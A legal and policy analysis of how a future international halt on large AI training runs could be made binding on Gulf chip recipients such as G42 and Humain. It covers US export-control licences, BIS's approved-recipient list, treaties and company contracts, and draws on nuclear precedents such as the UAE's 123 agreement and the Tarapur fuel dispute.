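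Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* lists the main security measures as physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, strict procedures for authorising users, and the separation of regulated systems from others. G42 also monitors the systems continuously and keeps logs. The controls draw on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US government's standards agency. Most of G42's measures protect the chips from outsiders and would not restrict the company's own training.

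After the UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, G42 announced plans for a further compliance layer that could be more useful in a training halt. It would verify where the regulated chips are and who has physical control of them. It would also use cryptographic methods to track how much computing G42's clusters do, and give regulators a channel for dealing with the company. G42 wants the monitoring to be continuous, whereas older compliance systems rely on periodic audits.

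If reliable, such a record would make a large training run hard to hide. Inspectors could calculate the total FLOP from how many chips a customer used, how fast the chips ran and for how long. They would still need a way to tell training from the everyday use of finished models.

So far G42 has announced that it intends to build this layer, which it would run itself. Public accounts do not cover how much of the record American officials would see, or whether they could check it independently.

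### The July 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased the terms for the UAE on 10 July 2026. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) attributes the change to the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during Operation Epic Fury, and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre investments with investments in the United States.

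The UAE's move to Country Group A:5 mainly helps buyers of goods other than chips. It made Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) available, a licence exception that covers some military items, satellites and equipment for oil and gas production. Only recipients that BIS has approved for STA may use it in the UAE. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) lists seven more exceptions that exporters can now use in some circumstances because the UAE has left the groups of countries that raise weapons concerns.

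Supplement No. 8, the list of approved recipients, is the important part for AI chips. It covers UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It names two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. It also approves eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

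An exporter can send chips to these recipients without a licence if the final recipient and every end user have approval. BIS did not specify in the rule whether customers who rent computing power from G42 over the internet count as end users. If they don't, G42 could rent the chips to companies BIS has never vetted, as long as it followed the end-use rules.

Other companies can ask to join the list. According to the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications can take up to 90 days, and the Defense and Energy Departments may review them, but neither has a stated role in decisions about the list. When a company asks to use STA, BIS will weigh national security, foreign policy and the company's record of compliance. BIS set out no separate test for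 chips but will presumably consider much the same things.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. The regulation itself makes no exception for a company that does become American, so BIS would apparently still have to issue a notice to extend that company's approval.

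BIS did not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis points out. The term could mean a company with American owners, an American headquarters or simply an American registration. BIS may intend the same test as in its November 2026 rule, which counted a company as American if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the US. Moving its headquarters would be easier for G42 than giving up Emirati control, since its chair is the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Either change could make a halt easier to enforce, because the US government would have more direct authority over G42.

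G42's entry had not changed by 26 August 2026, when CustomsMobile, a site that tracks US trade regulations, last checked it. BIS's summary of its November rule does not mention any change to the list either.

### What the list requires of the recipients

Supplement No. 8 contains no security requirements. In it, BIS lists each company and what it may receive, but does not limit the number of chips or require guards, staff screening, activity logs, audits or reports. STA does have conditions, including certifications, notifications and record-keeping, but approved recipients can get AI chips without using STA, so those conditions don't apply to ordinary chip shipments.

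BIS published more demanding terms for buyers in China. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required recipients of certain chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The rule also capped exporters' total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount they sold for use in the United States. BIS trusts the UAE far more than China, and has an export control officer there who works with the local authorities. Even so, the published list does not require G42 to keep the Regulated Technology Environment running.

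Core42 argues in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, that the upgrade will improve security, and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calls some of the commentary on it inaccurate. G42 and Core42 have a strong incentive to keep their safeguards before their approval comes up in April, because BIS may consider their record then, but this incentive is weaker than a legal duty. Morgan Lewis also expects the existing frameworks to shape what American officials ask of other companies in the region.

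### Do the older conditions still apply?

G42 and Microsoft received chips before July 2026 under licences with conditions, but a provision in Part 750 probably ended those conditions. Under that provision, exporters who shipped goods under licence conditions, and foreign recipients who agreed to those conditions, are "no longer bound by these conditions" once the same goods can be exported without a licence.

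The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has interpreted this provision broadly. Its *SNAP-R FAQs* apply the provision to the "validated end-user" programme, under which BIS approves trusted foreign buyers in advance. If a change in the control list removes the licence requirement for an item, the programme's conditions stop applying both to new shipments and to the buyer's "ongoing use" of items it already has.

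On that reading, the known conditions stand as follows:

| Permission | Recipient | Known conditions | Probably still in force? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, September 2024 | Microsoft-run site in the UAE | Keep out people linked to China and other embargoed countries; train no models for them | No | Axios |
| Licences, September 2025 | Microsoft | Unpublished | No | Microsoft |
| Approval, November 2025 | G42 | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | No | Commerce Department |
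| Approval, November 2025 | Humain | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | Yes | Commerce Department |
| Cerebras licences, disclosed May 2026 | G42 | Security and compliance duties for seller and customer | No | Cerebras |
| Cerebras licences, disclosed May 2026 | MBZUAI | Security and compliance duties for seller and customer | Yes, unless BIS counts the university as a government agency | Cerebras |

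BIS could dispute this by arguing that the provision applies only when a rule removes an item's licence requirement for a whole country, which is closer to the situation in its published answer. The July rule removed the requirement only for certain recipients, and most other buyers in the UAE still need a licence for the same chips. But an exporter can now send G42 an identical chip without a licence, which seems to be what the provision requires. The July rule also doesn't say that the old conditions continue, although BIS could have included that.

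Some restrictions would remain in any case. BIS can still punish violations committed before July. The chips remain subject to the EAR, so G42 generally could not transfer them to an unapproved Emirati company without a licence. Private promises such as the IGAA do not depend on the licences and would continue for as long as their terms provide.

The April 2027 expiry probably wouldn't bring the old conditions back. If G42's approval lapses, new shipments will need licences again, and BIS can attach conditions to those licences. But Part 750 has no provision for reviving conditions that have ended, and the July rule doesn't require G42 to return chips or switch them off. G42 might therefore keep every chip it had received by April with no licence conditions attached, unless BIS wrote new rules for chips already in the country.

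### The end-use rules that remain

Being on the list does not exempt anyone from Part 744 of the EAR, which requires a licence for certain uses and users even when the goods would not otherwise need one. Morgan Lewis says companies must still not deal in chips when they know of a violation, and that "knowing" includes being aware that one is highly probable. An exporter that ignored strong signs of diversion by G42 could therefore break the law even though G42 is on the list.

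Part 744 now also contains the November 2026 restriction on data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies worldwide when an exporter knows its chips will go into such a data centre. It also covers customers from Macau and the other D:5 countries, and a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A later change of use, such as G42 switching chips from an Emirati customer to a large Chinese one, could also require a licence.

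BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A GB300 doing 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 40,000, so about 300 of them would reach the threshold. Fewer may be enough, since the chip can have a higher TPP when it works with shorter numbers. Running at 40% of full speed for three months, 300 GB300s would complete roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of what G42's 35,000 approved chips could do in the same time.

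BIS adds up the computing in data centres that share resources over a network, so a company cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting the work between sites. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

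This rule partly replaces the training ban in Microsoft's 2024 licence, and it covers the clusters that G42 runs itself. BIS chose to restrict the supply of computing, whether or not it is used for training. Data-centre owners can measure the computing they supply more easily than they can find out what customers do with it. The drafters of a halt clause would also have to choose between restricting training and restricting all computing, but the second option would stop the everyday use of finished models too.

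The rule does not restrict G42 when it trains models for itself or for an Emirati, European or American customer. If no other end-use rule applied, G42 could use all its chips for one very large training run. The rule also does not restore the older licence conditions on building access, staff or reporting.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia did not get an upgrade in July. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored the formal licence requirement for the country groups that originally brought the kingdom under the chip controls. BIS also extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted American companies there if exporters report their shipments. The exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia, so American projects there, such as the planned AWS and xAI sites, would also need licences.

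Humain therefore remains bound by the security and reporting requirements of November 2025, though their details are unclear. It will also need more licences to buy the 600,000 Nvidia chips it says it plans to buy, about 17 times the number approved then, and BIS can add terms to each one. BIS has given up that opportunity with G42 until at least April 2027, unless it changes the list sooner.

The difference may not last. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States offers similar treatment to other Gulf partners. If BIS gave Humain licence-free access on the same terms, the conditions on Humain's existing chips would probably end too, unless BIS expressly kept them.

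## Can an export permission bind a recipient to a duty that does not yet exist?

An export permission can probably bind a recipient to a future duty, as long as the chips still need a licence. BIS may attach conditions to a licence and later change them without notice, so a condition could require a recipient to observe a training halt that governments have not yet agreed to. A later US administration could drop the duty just as easily. BIS could also impose a similar duty through its list of approved recipients, and governments or companies could create one by agreement. These routes would cover some chips that a licence condition misses.

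### A condition in the licence

The U.S. Code lists the purposes for which the government may control exports. AI training is not among them, but a halt could fall under either of two others, carrying out US foreign policy and carrying out "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements". The second is broad enough that it probably includes a political declaration, but BIS could not rely on it until the United States had joined a halt. Before then, BIS would have to cite foreign policy or a national security aim, such as keeping exports out of weapons programmes. It would therefore have a weaker legal basis when it wrote the clause than when it needed to use it.

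Congress also wanted the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and allowed officials to use these powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it listed. An opponent could object that a halt might slow American AI companies as well as foreign ones. But most export controls cost American companies some sales, and few would be lawful if each had to advance every objective. Courts would also have few chances to decide the point, because Congress exempted export controls from the U.S. Code sections under which companies usually challenge agency decisions. A constitutional claim might still be possible.

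Congress expressly allowed the Commerce Department to impose licence conditions on foreign companies as well as American ones. Those conditions can require action as well as forbid it, because the penalties section of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "refrain from engaging in any conduct required by" a licence. If Humain's licence required it to stop a training run and it carried on, it would break US law.

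BIS needs a condition like this because it has little direct power over training. Its main powers cover the movement of goods. It can also regulate what Americans do abroad, but only for a short list of subjects, such as missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military or intelligence services. Commercial AI training is not on the list, so BIS could not simply forbid an American engineer to help Humain with a large training run. It could, however, make it a condition of the export that Humain not use the chips for such a run.

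The most serious objection to a halt condition is that it would be too vague to enforce. "Comply with any later training halt" doesn't specify which states must agree, how large a run must be to be covered, or who decides the halt has begun. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that Humain had wilfully broken such a duty, and BIS would have to defend a civil penalty at a formal hearing.

BIS could solve most of this by tying the duty to a notice that it would issue later. The licence would require Humain to stop any training run above a limit that BIS published after governments had agreed to a halt. Humain would not know the limit when it accepted the chips, but it would know it by the time the duty applied. BIS already uses conditions of this kind. Its January 2026 terms for chips going to China, published in the Federal Register, include the cap tied to the exporter's US sales, which the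 exporter can't know in advance. They also bar diverting chip-factory capacity from American customers to make the chips for China, and whether an exporter can comply with that depends on later orders.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might not need to write a halt clause into licences in advance. Under Part 750, it may revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It could therefore wait until governments agreed on a halt and then add the duty to existing licences.

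The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed licences in bulk before, as two orders in its *Part 736* show. In 1998 it revoked older re-export permissions that had no expiry date, immediately for countries it considered sponsors of terrorism and after two months for the rest. In 2015 it used a single order to revise the conditions on many existing licences so that they would still cover Cuba, which had just left the group of countries named in those conditions.

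The 2015 order kept an existing restriction in place, though, while a halt would be a new restriction on chips that in many cases would already be running. Humain could argue that it had bought them on different terms. A clause that Humain accepted at the start, preferably with a written acknowledgement, would greatly weaken that argument.

The clause would also help with delivered chips, because a condition on use continues after delivery. If BIS revokes a licence, it can stop further shipments and order goods in transit to turn back, but Part 750 gives it no similar power to recall goods that have arrived. The EAR also prohibit anyone from using, servicing or financing an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If Humain broke a halt condition, its suppliers could need BIS's permission to maintain the chips.

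Some evidence suggests that BIS thinks it could order a data centre to stop using installed chips. In May 2026 it issued guidance on its licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), genuine data-centre operators who follow the EAR need not stop using their chips because of that guidance, "until further notice from BIS". The quoted phrase suggests that BIS wanted to keep the option of ordering them to stop. But the guidance seems to have been aimed at chips that may have lacked a required licence, and BIS would have a weaker case against chips that arrived lawfully.

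A later administration could easily abandon a licence condition. BIS could delete it without a vote in Congress or public comment, or could stop enforcing it. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the worldwide chip rule it had issued four months earlier, and it formally removed most of that rule only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster recounts. BIS also published a rule on affiliates of restricted companies on 30 September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later, according to the Federal Register.

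The condition could also end without US officials intending it. Licence conditions end when the same goods no longer need a licence, so a halt clause in G42's older licences would probably have ended in July 2026.

### A condition of the approved list

For G42 and Core42, BIS could instead make a halt commitment a condition of listing on Supplement No. 8. Companies seek approval by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, and the July rule does not prevent BIS from requiring a commitment in return. Congress allowed the department to attach conditions to "other authorizations" as well as to licences, and BIS calls G42's entry an authorisation in the supplement. A good time to ask for the commitment would be April 2027, when the two companies' approval expires.

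BIS could amend the list within days. The July rule took effect on the day it went on public display, and the November rule took three days. BIS did not have to invite comments on either rule first. The Federal Register sets out a timetable for adding a company but none for removing one. BIS can also suspend or revoke any licence exception, including STA, under the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*.

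It is less clear what would happen if a listed company broke its promise. The EAR's general prohibition on breaking conditions covers licences, licence exceptions and orders, but G42's approval for chips is none of these. The penalties section of the law also covers breaches of any "other authorization", so BIS would probably have a case if it printed the halt condition in the supplement.

A promise that appeared only in G42's application would be weaker. By law, statements to the Commerce Department about an authorisation remain in effect, and a company whose intentions change must tell the department immediately in writing. This duty doesn't force the company to keep its promise. If G42 had been sincere when it applied, it could later notify BIS that it no longer intended to observe a halt, and carry on training. BIS could then remove G42 from the list, but that would only affect future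 shipments.

The list does offer one way to cover older chips. BIS could require G42, in return for new chips, to make a commitment that covers every US-controlled chip it already holds, including those whose licence conditions probably ended in July. This would work only while G42 wanted more American chips, and a later administration could remove the requirement as quickly as BIS had added it.

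BIS has already limited G42's approval to nine months and tied its renewal to whether G42 becomes a US company, which is a bigger demand than a promise about training would be. This weakens the possible objection that BIS created the list to spare trusted recipients this kind of negotiation, and that a halt condition would turn it back into a licensing system.

BIS could also impose a halt without asking for any promise, by writing a new end-use rule in Part 744 that requires a licence to use advanced chips in training runs above a set size. Part 744 applies to companies on the list too. The November rule on Chinese customers is a close model. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, even when the current holder had no part in the original sale.

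However, a halt would often mean stopping an existing use. If G42 had been training large models on the same chips since 2026 and continued, it could argue that its use had not changed. BIS faced a similar problem in November with data centres that already served Chinese companies. It threatened them with a penalty that would affect their next chips, not the ones they already had. BIS could try to define each new training run as a new use, but that would be an untested reading of its powers.

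### An agreement between governments

The UAE or Saudi Arabia could promise the United States that it would observe a future training halt. This promise could cover more clusters than any other route, because a government can regulate every cluster on its territory, regardless of who supplied the chips or when they arrived. Companies would have no duty to halt under the promise until their government passed a law or gave an order.

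Such a promise could be a treaty or a political commitment. In international law, a treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be legally binding, whatever they call it. A political commitment has no legal force, although breaking one can damage a government's reputation and relationships. The US–UAE framework of May 2025 appears from official summaries to be a political commitment, and Chavez still described the agreement on chip exports as preliminary five months later. A halt promise added to that framework would probably be political too, unless the two governments wrote it to be legally binding.

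They could also agree only to negotiate about a halt when the time came. This would commit the UAE to very little, because a state that has promised to negotiate must do so in good faith but does not have to reach an agreement. A training run could finish while the talks continued. International courts are also reluctant to infer a duty to negotiate from friendly language. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ruled that Chile had no obligation to negotiate with Bolivia over access to the Pacific, despite decades of statements and diplomatic notes on the subject.

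A promise to observe any halt that other states later agree to would be much stronger. States have accepted comparable duties before. Members of the United Nations agree in its Charter to carry out the Security Council's future decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to both.

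A Security Council order might make a halt clause unnecessary. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, the Council could declare large training runs a threat to peace and order every country to stop them, provided that at least nine of its fifteen members voted in favor and no permanent member vetoed the order. The clause would matter more if the order failed, for example because Russia vetoed it.

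A Gulf government could reasonably object that both precedents gave it a role in the later decisions, or at least fixed their subject in advance, whereas a promise to obey any halt written by any group of states would be more open-ended. The governments could answer this by limiting the promise to a halt that named countries had joined, or to training runs above a minimum size. The promise would still bind the UAE to a duty that did not exist when it signed.

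BIS can also get a narrower promise through a routine procedure, by requiring an assurance from the foreign government before it approves a licence. Under Part 750, the State Department has ten days to approach that government, and BIS should issue the licence within five days of receiving the assurance. A promise that Humain would not use the chips for large training runs during a halt would fit this procedure well. Even if the assurance had no legal force, BIS could write the same duty into Humain's licence.

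A new president can easily leave a political commitment, as President Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A treaty is harder to leave lawfully, since a state normally has to follow its withdrawal terms, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. If the United States and the UAE were the only parties to a treaty, the United States could also agree to release the UAE from its promise.

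### A contract between companies

A supplier or cloud company could put a halt clause in its contract with a Gulf company, but the clause would bind only the companies that signed. The IGAA between Microsoft and G42 already includes a general promise to comply with the law, which could cover a halt if the United States wrote one into its regulations.

The law that governs the IGAA is not public. Arbitration in London does not necessarily mean that English law applies, but if English law does apply, the wording of a halt clause would matter a good deal. English courts do not enforce a bare agreement to agree, but they do enforce terms that a third party will settle, such as a price set by an independent valuer. A promise to "agree on suitable limits if a halt occurs" would therefore probably fail. A promise to observe limits published by BIS or by the states taking part in the halt would probably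 hold, though the duty would begin only once limits were published.

Many long-term contracts also have a change-in-law clause, which adjusts the parties' duties or shares the cost when new legislation affects them. If G42 had sold a customer three months of training and a new law then required it to halt, the clause could protect it from a claim for damages. But a political declaration is not usually a change in the law, so if the UAE announced its support for a halt without passing a law, G42 could be liable to its customers for complying.

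Under English arbitration law, arbitrators can order a company to stop doing something, as well as award money, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An order could come quickly if the IGAA uses the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration, which require an emergency arbitrator to decide within 14 days of being appointed, but neither company has disclosed which rules apply. Enforcing an order against a cluster in Abu Dhabi might still require the help of an Emirati court, which could refuse on grounds of public policy, especially if the UAE government opposed the halt.

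The main weakness of this route is that Microsoft, the company with the right to enforce the contract, may not want to. It owns part of G42 and would gain little from idle data centres. English law partly solves this by allowing a contract to give a named outsider the right to enforce one of its terms. The companies could name the US government, which could then act without waiting for Microsoft. Once the US government had told G42 that it accepted this right, the companies could not remove or weaken it without the government's consent, unless the contract allowed them to.

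A new administration could not cancel a private contract the way BIS can cancel a licence condition. But if the contract only promised obedience to US law, the administration could end the recipient's duty to halt by repealing the halt regulation. A promise to observe the international halt itself would still bind the recipient after the repeal.

### A halt in 2028

Suppose that in March 2028 the United States, China and several other countries agree to stop all training runs above 10^26 FLOP, starting on 1 June. The UAE and Saudi Arabia do not join. G42 and Humain each have 35,000 GB300s that arrived during 2026. At 40% of full speed, either company could pass the limit with a single training run of about 33 days.

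Humain's chips came under a licence approved in November 2025. With the standard four-year term, that licence would still be valid in 2028, and BIS could revise it to require a halt. Humain would probably dispute a new duty on chips it had been using for two years. If it had accepted a halt clause beforehand, BIS would only have to publish the limit, and Humain would have to stop by 1 June. BIS could still get such a clause for the 2026 chips by making it a condition of Humain's next licence.

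G42 would be harder to bind, because it probably has no licence conditions left to revise. BIS could threaten to withhold future chips or write a new end-use rule, though it is uncertain whether such a rule would cover existing uses. If BIS had renewed G42's approval in April 2027 on condition that G42 observe a training halt on all its chips, G42 would have a duty much like Humain's.

The US government could cite the UAE's 2025 promise to align its security regulations with American ones, and the UAE could answer that this promise did not cover a halt. If the UAE had made a binding promise to observe later halts, it would have to stop G42's training on all the company's clusters by 1 June. Saudi Arabia would have to do the same with Humain if it had made the same promise.

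The IGAA would add the least. If BIS put the halt into its regulations, Microsoft could probably demand that G42 comply on the systems the agreement covers. But Microsoft operates those systems, so it could stop a run on them without going to arbitration. Humain has no known agreement of this kind.

Now suppose a new president takes office on 20 January 2029 and abandons the halt, while China and the other countries keep to it. Suppose also that each duty in the table was in place before the halt began.

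| Route | Who owes the duty | Are the 2026 chips covered? | What happens in January 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Humain | Yes, if Humain accepted the condition for those chips | BIS can delete it at once |
| Approved-list condition | G42 and Core42 | Only if their commitment extends to chips they already hold | BIS can delete it at once |
| Treaty with the United States | The Gulf government | Yes, including chips from other suppliers | The United States can release the Gulf government |
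| Political commitment to the United States | The Gulf government, without legal force | Yes, if the wording is broad enough | The United States can drop it by announcement |
| Contract between companies | The companies that signed | Only on the systems the contract covers | The duty ends if it depends on US law, but not if it refers to the international halt |

In most of these cases China could not insist that the Gulf halt continue, because the Gulf states and companies would have made their promises only to the United States or to an American company. The duty would outlast a change of US president only if it were also owed to the other countries in the halt. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could take on that wider duty by signing the halt agreement, or by giving a binding promise to all its members when they accepted the chips.

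## Have nuclear and arms suppliers imposed such duties before?

Nuclear suppliers have persuaded some countries to give up whole technologies. The UAE did so in 2009, but it knew exactly what it was giving up before any exports began. When the United States added a condition to an existing fuel deal with India in 1978, India refused, and thirty years later Washington dropped the demand. No recipient in the four cases here promised to obey a rule that other states had yet to write, which a halt clause would require.

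### The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium

Enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, in uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched from under 1% to between 3% and 5%, and the same machines can continue to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. The other main route to bomb material is reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The law does not require those countries to give up enrichment or reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026).

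Article 7 of the UAE's 123 agreement, which appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), forbids the UAE to have enrichment or reprocessing plants anywhere on its territory, whoever supplies them. No earlier American partner had accepted such a ban in a 123 agreement. This ban is the closest Gulf precedent for a halt clause, because a Gulf government accepted a binding limit on its whole territory in return for American technology.

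The UAE gave up little at the time by accepting the ban, though. It had already announced in March 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad, and the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply. The two governments signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009, then reopened the text, mainly to add the ban, and signed again in May. So the UAE accepted a new duty after a first signature, but the duty matched its own policy and exports had not started.

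If the UAE commits a material violation, the United States may end cooperation and terminate the agreement with 90 days' notice. It may also demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium the UAE has produced with them, but it must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. If the breach was accidental and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give it time to do so. The two governments must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that both accept, so neither can take the other to court or arbitration without its consent.

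The main duties, including the enrichment ban, outlast the agreement and continue for as long as any of the supplied material or equipment remains in the UAE and is still usable. By contrast, the conditions on G42's chip licences probably ended in July 2026, even though its chips stayed where they were.

The negotiators were much more cautious about future rules. Both countries must follow guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, on guarding nuclear material. But later versions of that guidance apply only if "agreed to by the Parties". If the IAEA tightens its guidance, the UAE can refuse the change and keep to the old version. Under a halt clause, the UAE would have to accept the later rule without a second chance to refuse.

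### Equal terms and the Saudi agreement

In a minute attached to the 2009 agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The promise extends to later deals because it covers terms that Washington may grant "from time to time". It is the most open-ended term in the agreement, and it binds the United States rather than the UAE.

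The remedy is weak. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations about an amendment. The United States does not have to agree to the amendment, and the enrichment ban stays in force during the consultations.

Saudi Arabia's new nuclear agreement with the United States will probably test this promise soon. The two countries' energy ministers signed it in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). Congress can block it only by passing a resolution of disapproval that becomes law. On 3 December, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the Washington think tank AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, but warned that the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could make implementation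 difficult.

The agreement does not ban enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The two governments will spend two years studying whether it would be commercially viable. If the study favours enrichment, one option is for the United States to build and run a plant in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudi staff access to the technology. Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study is negative, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years.

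Analysts disagree about how much enrichment the agreement permits. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes a path to enrichment of up to 20%. Nephew writes in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) that Saudi Arabia may not go above 5% unless the United States agrees after a separate study. Both could be right if 20% is the most Washington could later approve. Nephew also thinks the American role in the studies and in choosing sites amounts to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. Two side letters on how the agreement will work remain classified, and the Arms Control Association suspects they cover enrichment.

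The Saudi terms on enrichment are almost certainly better than the UAE's, since they leave a possible route to it rather than banning it. Washington could answer that the Saudi terms are stricter in other ways, such as giving the United States a say over sites. Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE could ask to see the terms, but the United States may withhold details that its laws or its agreements with Riyadh keep confidential, possibly including the side letters.

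*US-Saudi nuclear deal*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, warns that the UAE may want enrichment too. The UAE does not appear to have asked for an amendment so far. If it does, the United States will have to choose between loosening its strongest nuclear agreement and telling a close partner that "equal terms" entitled it only to talks.

The same problem could arise with chips. If the UAE accepted a halt clause and Saudi Arabia then got chips without one, the UAE would have strong grounds to complain, even though no published chip deal promises equal terms. If the UAE obtained such a promise, Washington would need to ask both countries for the clause or risk losing the UAE's.

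The Saudi enrichment cap is also closer in form to a training halt than the UAE's ban is. It limits how far Saudi Arabia may take an activity that the agreement might otherwise allow, much as a FLOP limit would allow small training runs and forbid large ones. But the cap applies from the start and a later American decision could relax it, whereas a halt clause would limit the recipient only after a later decision. A government can judge the worst case more easily if the limit is already in place when it signs.

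President Trump's handling of the Saudi nuclear deal also shows why a Gulf government might distrust an open-ended promise. In the week it was signed, he announced that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (Gardner, 2026) reports that he repeated the demand when he sent the text to Congress. Saudi officials have avoided a public argument, according to AGSI, and it is unclear whether Washington will hold up exports over the issue.

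### Tarapur: a new condition on an old fuel deal

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for their expected thirty-year life. India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept inspections of it and not to reprocess it without American consent. Officials set out these terms at joint committee hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980). India did not promise to allow inspections at the nuclear sites it built for itself.

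In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium it had made in a Canadian research reactor with American heavy water. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without recognised nuclear weapons status to accept IAEA inspections at all their peaceful nuclear sites if they wanted more American fuel. Congress allowed a grace period of up to two years for negotiations. India replied that it would open all its sites only when every other country did, including the nuclear powers.

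In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, found that it could not approve two fuel shipments to Tarapur under the new law. The commission thought the law covered even applications filed before the September 1979 deadline if the fuel would leave after March 1980. The State Department argued that both applications fell within the grace period because the exporter had filed them before the deadline. President Carter overrode the commission in June.

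Carter's officials mainly worried about losing the promises India had already made, which India considered binding only while the United States kept supplying fuel. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned that without the shipments India might reprocess the used fuel, withdraw from inspections or send the material to another country. The United States had delivered more than 200 tons of uranium by then. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that the used fuel contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and called it a kind of "hostage".

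Christopher also feared that the Soviet Union would take over as supplier, at a time when the United States wanted India's support against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The case was the first test of the 1978 act, and Senators Abraham Ribicoff and John Glenn were more worried that an exception for India would make it very hard to refuse anyone else.

The dispute continued after the override. Only one of the two shipments had arrived by October 1982, when India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, answered questions in the upper house of parliament. The Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) records his argument that a law passed in 1978 could not alter an agreement made in 1963. American officials had replied that Congress would not let them supply the fuel.

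To resolve the dispute, the United States proposed in July 1982 that France supply the fuel and that the 1963 agreement otherwise stay the same. France then asked for some inspections to continue after the agreement ended in 1993, and Rao told parliament that India would not accept this. French fuel reached India in May 1983.

India therefore kept its reactors running without accepting the new American condition. Washington had asked France to step in because a substitute supplier would keep India's old promises in force, so France was not undercutting the United States as a rival supplier might in a dispute over chips. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* summarises a legal brief from about 1984 that treated France as America's delegate. The brief urged the United States to have France suspend deliveries until India accepted limits on the plutonium after 1993, because the threat would be useless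 once deliveries had ended.

The United States eventually dropped its own condition for India. Congress let the president waive it in 2006, and two years later the world's main nuclear exporters exempted India from some of their shared rules at Washington's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India opened a list of civil sites to inspection and kept its military ones closed. Its refusal had still left it isolated from nuclear trade for 34 years, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

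Humain could use Rao's argument if BIS added a training-halt condition to its existing chip licences. Its legal position would be weaker than India's, since BIS can revise a licence and the United States has made no known promise to supply Humain for thirty years.

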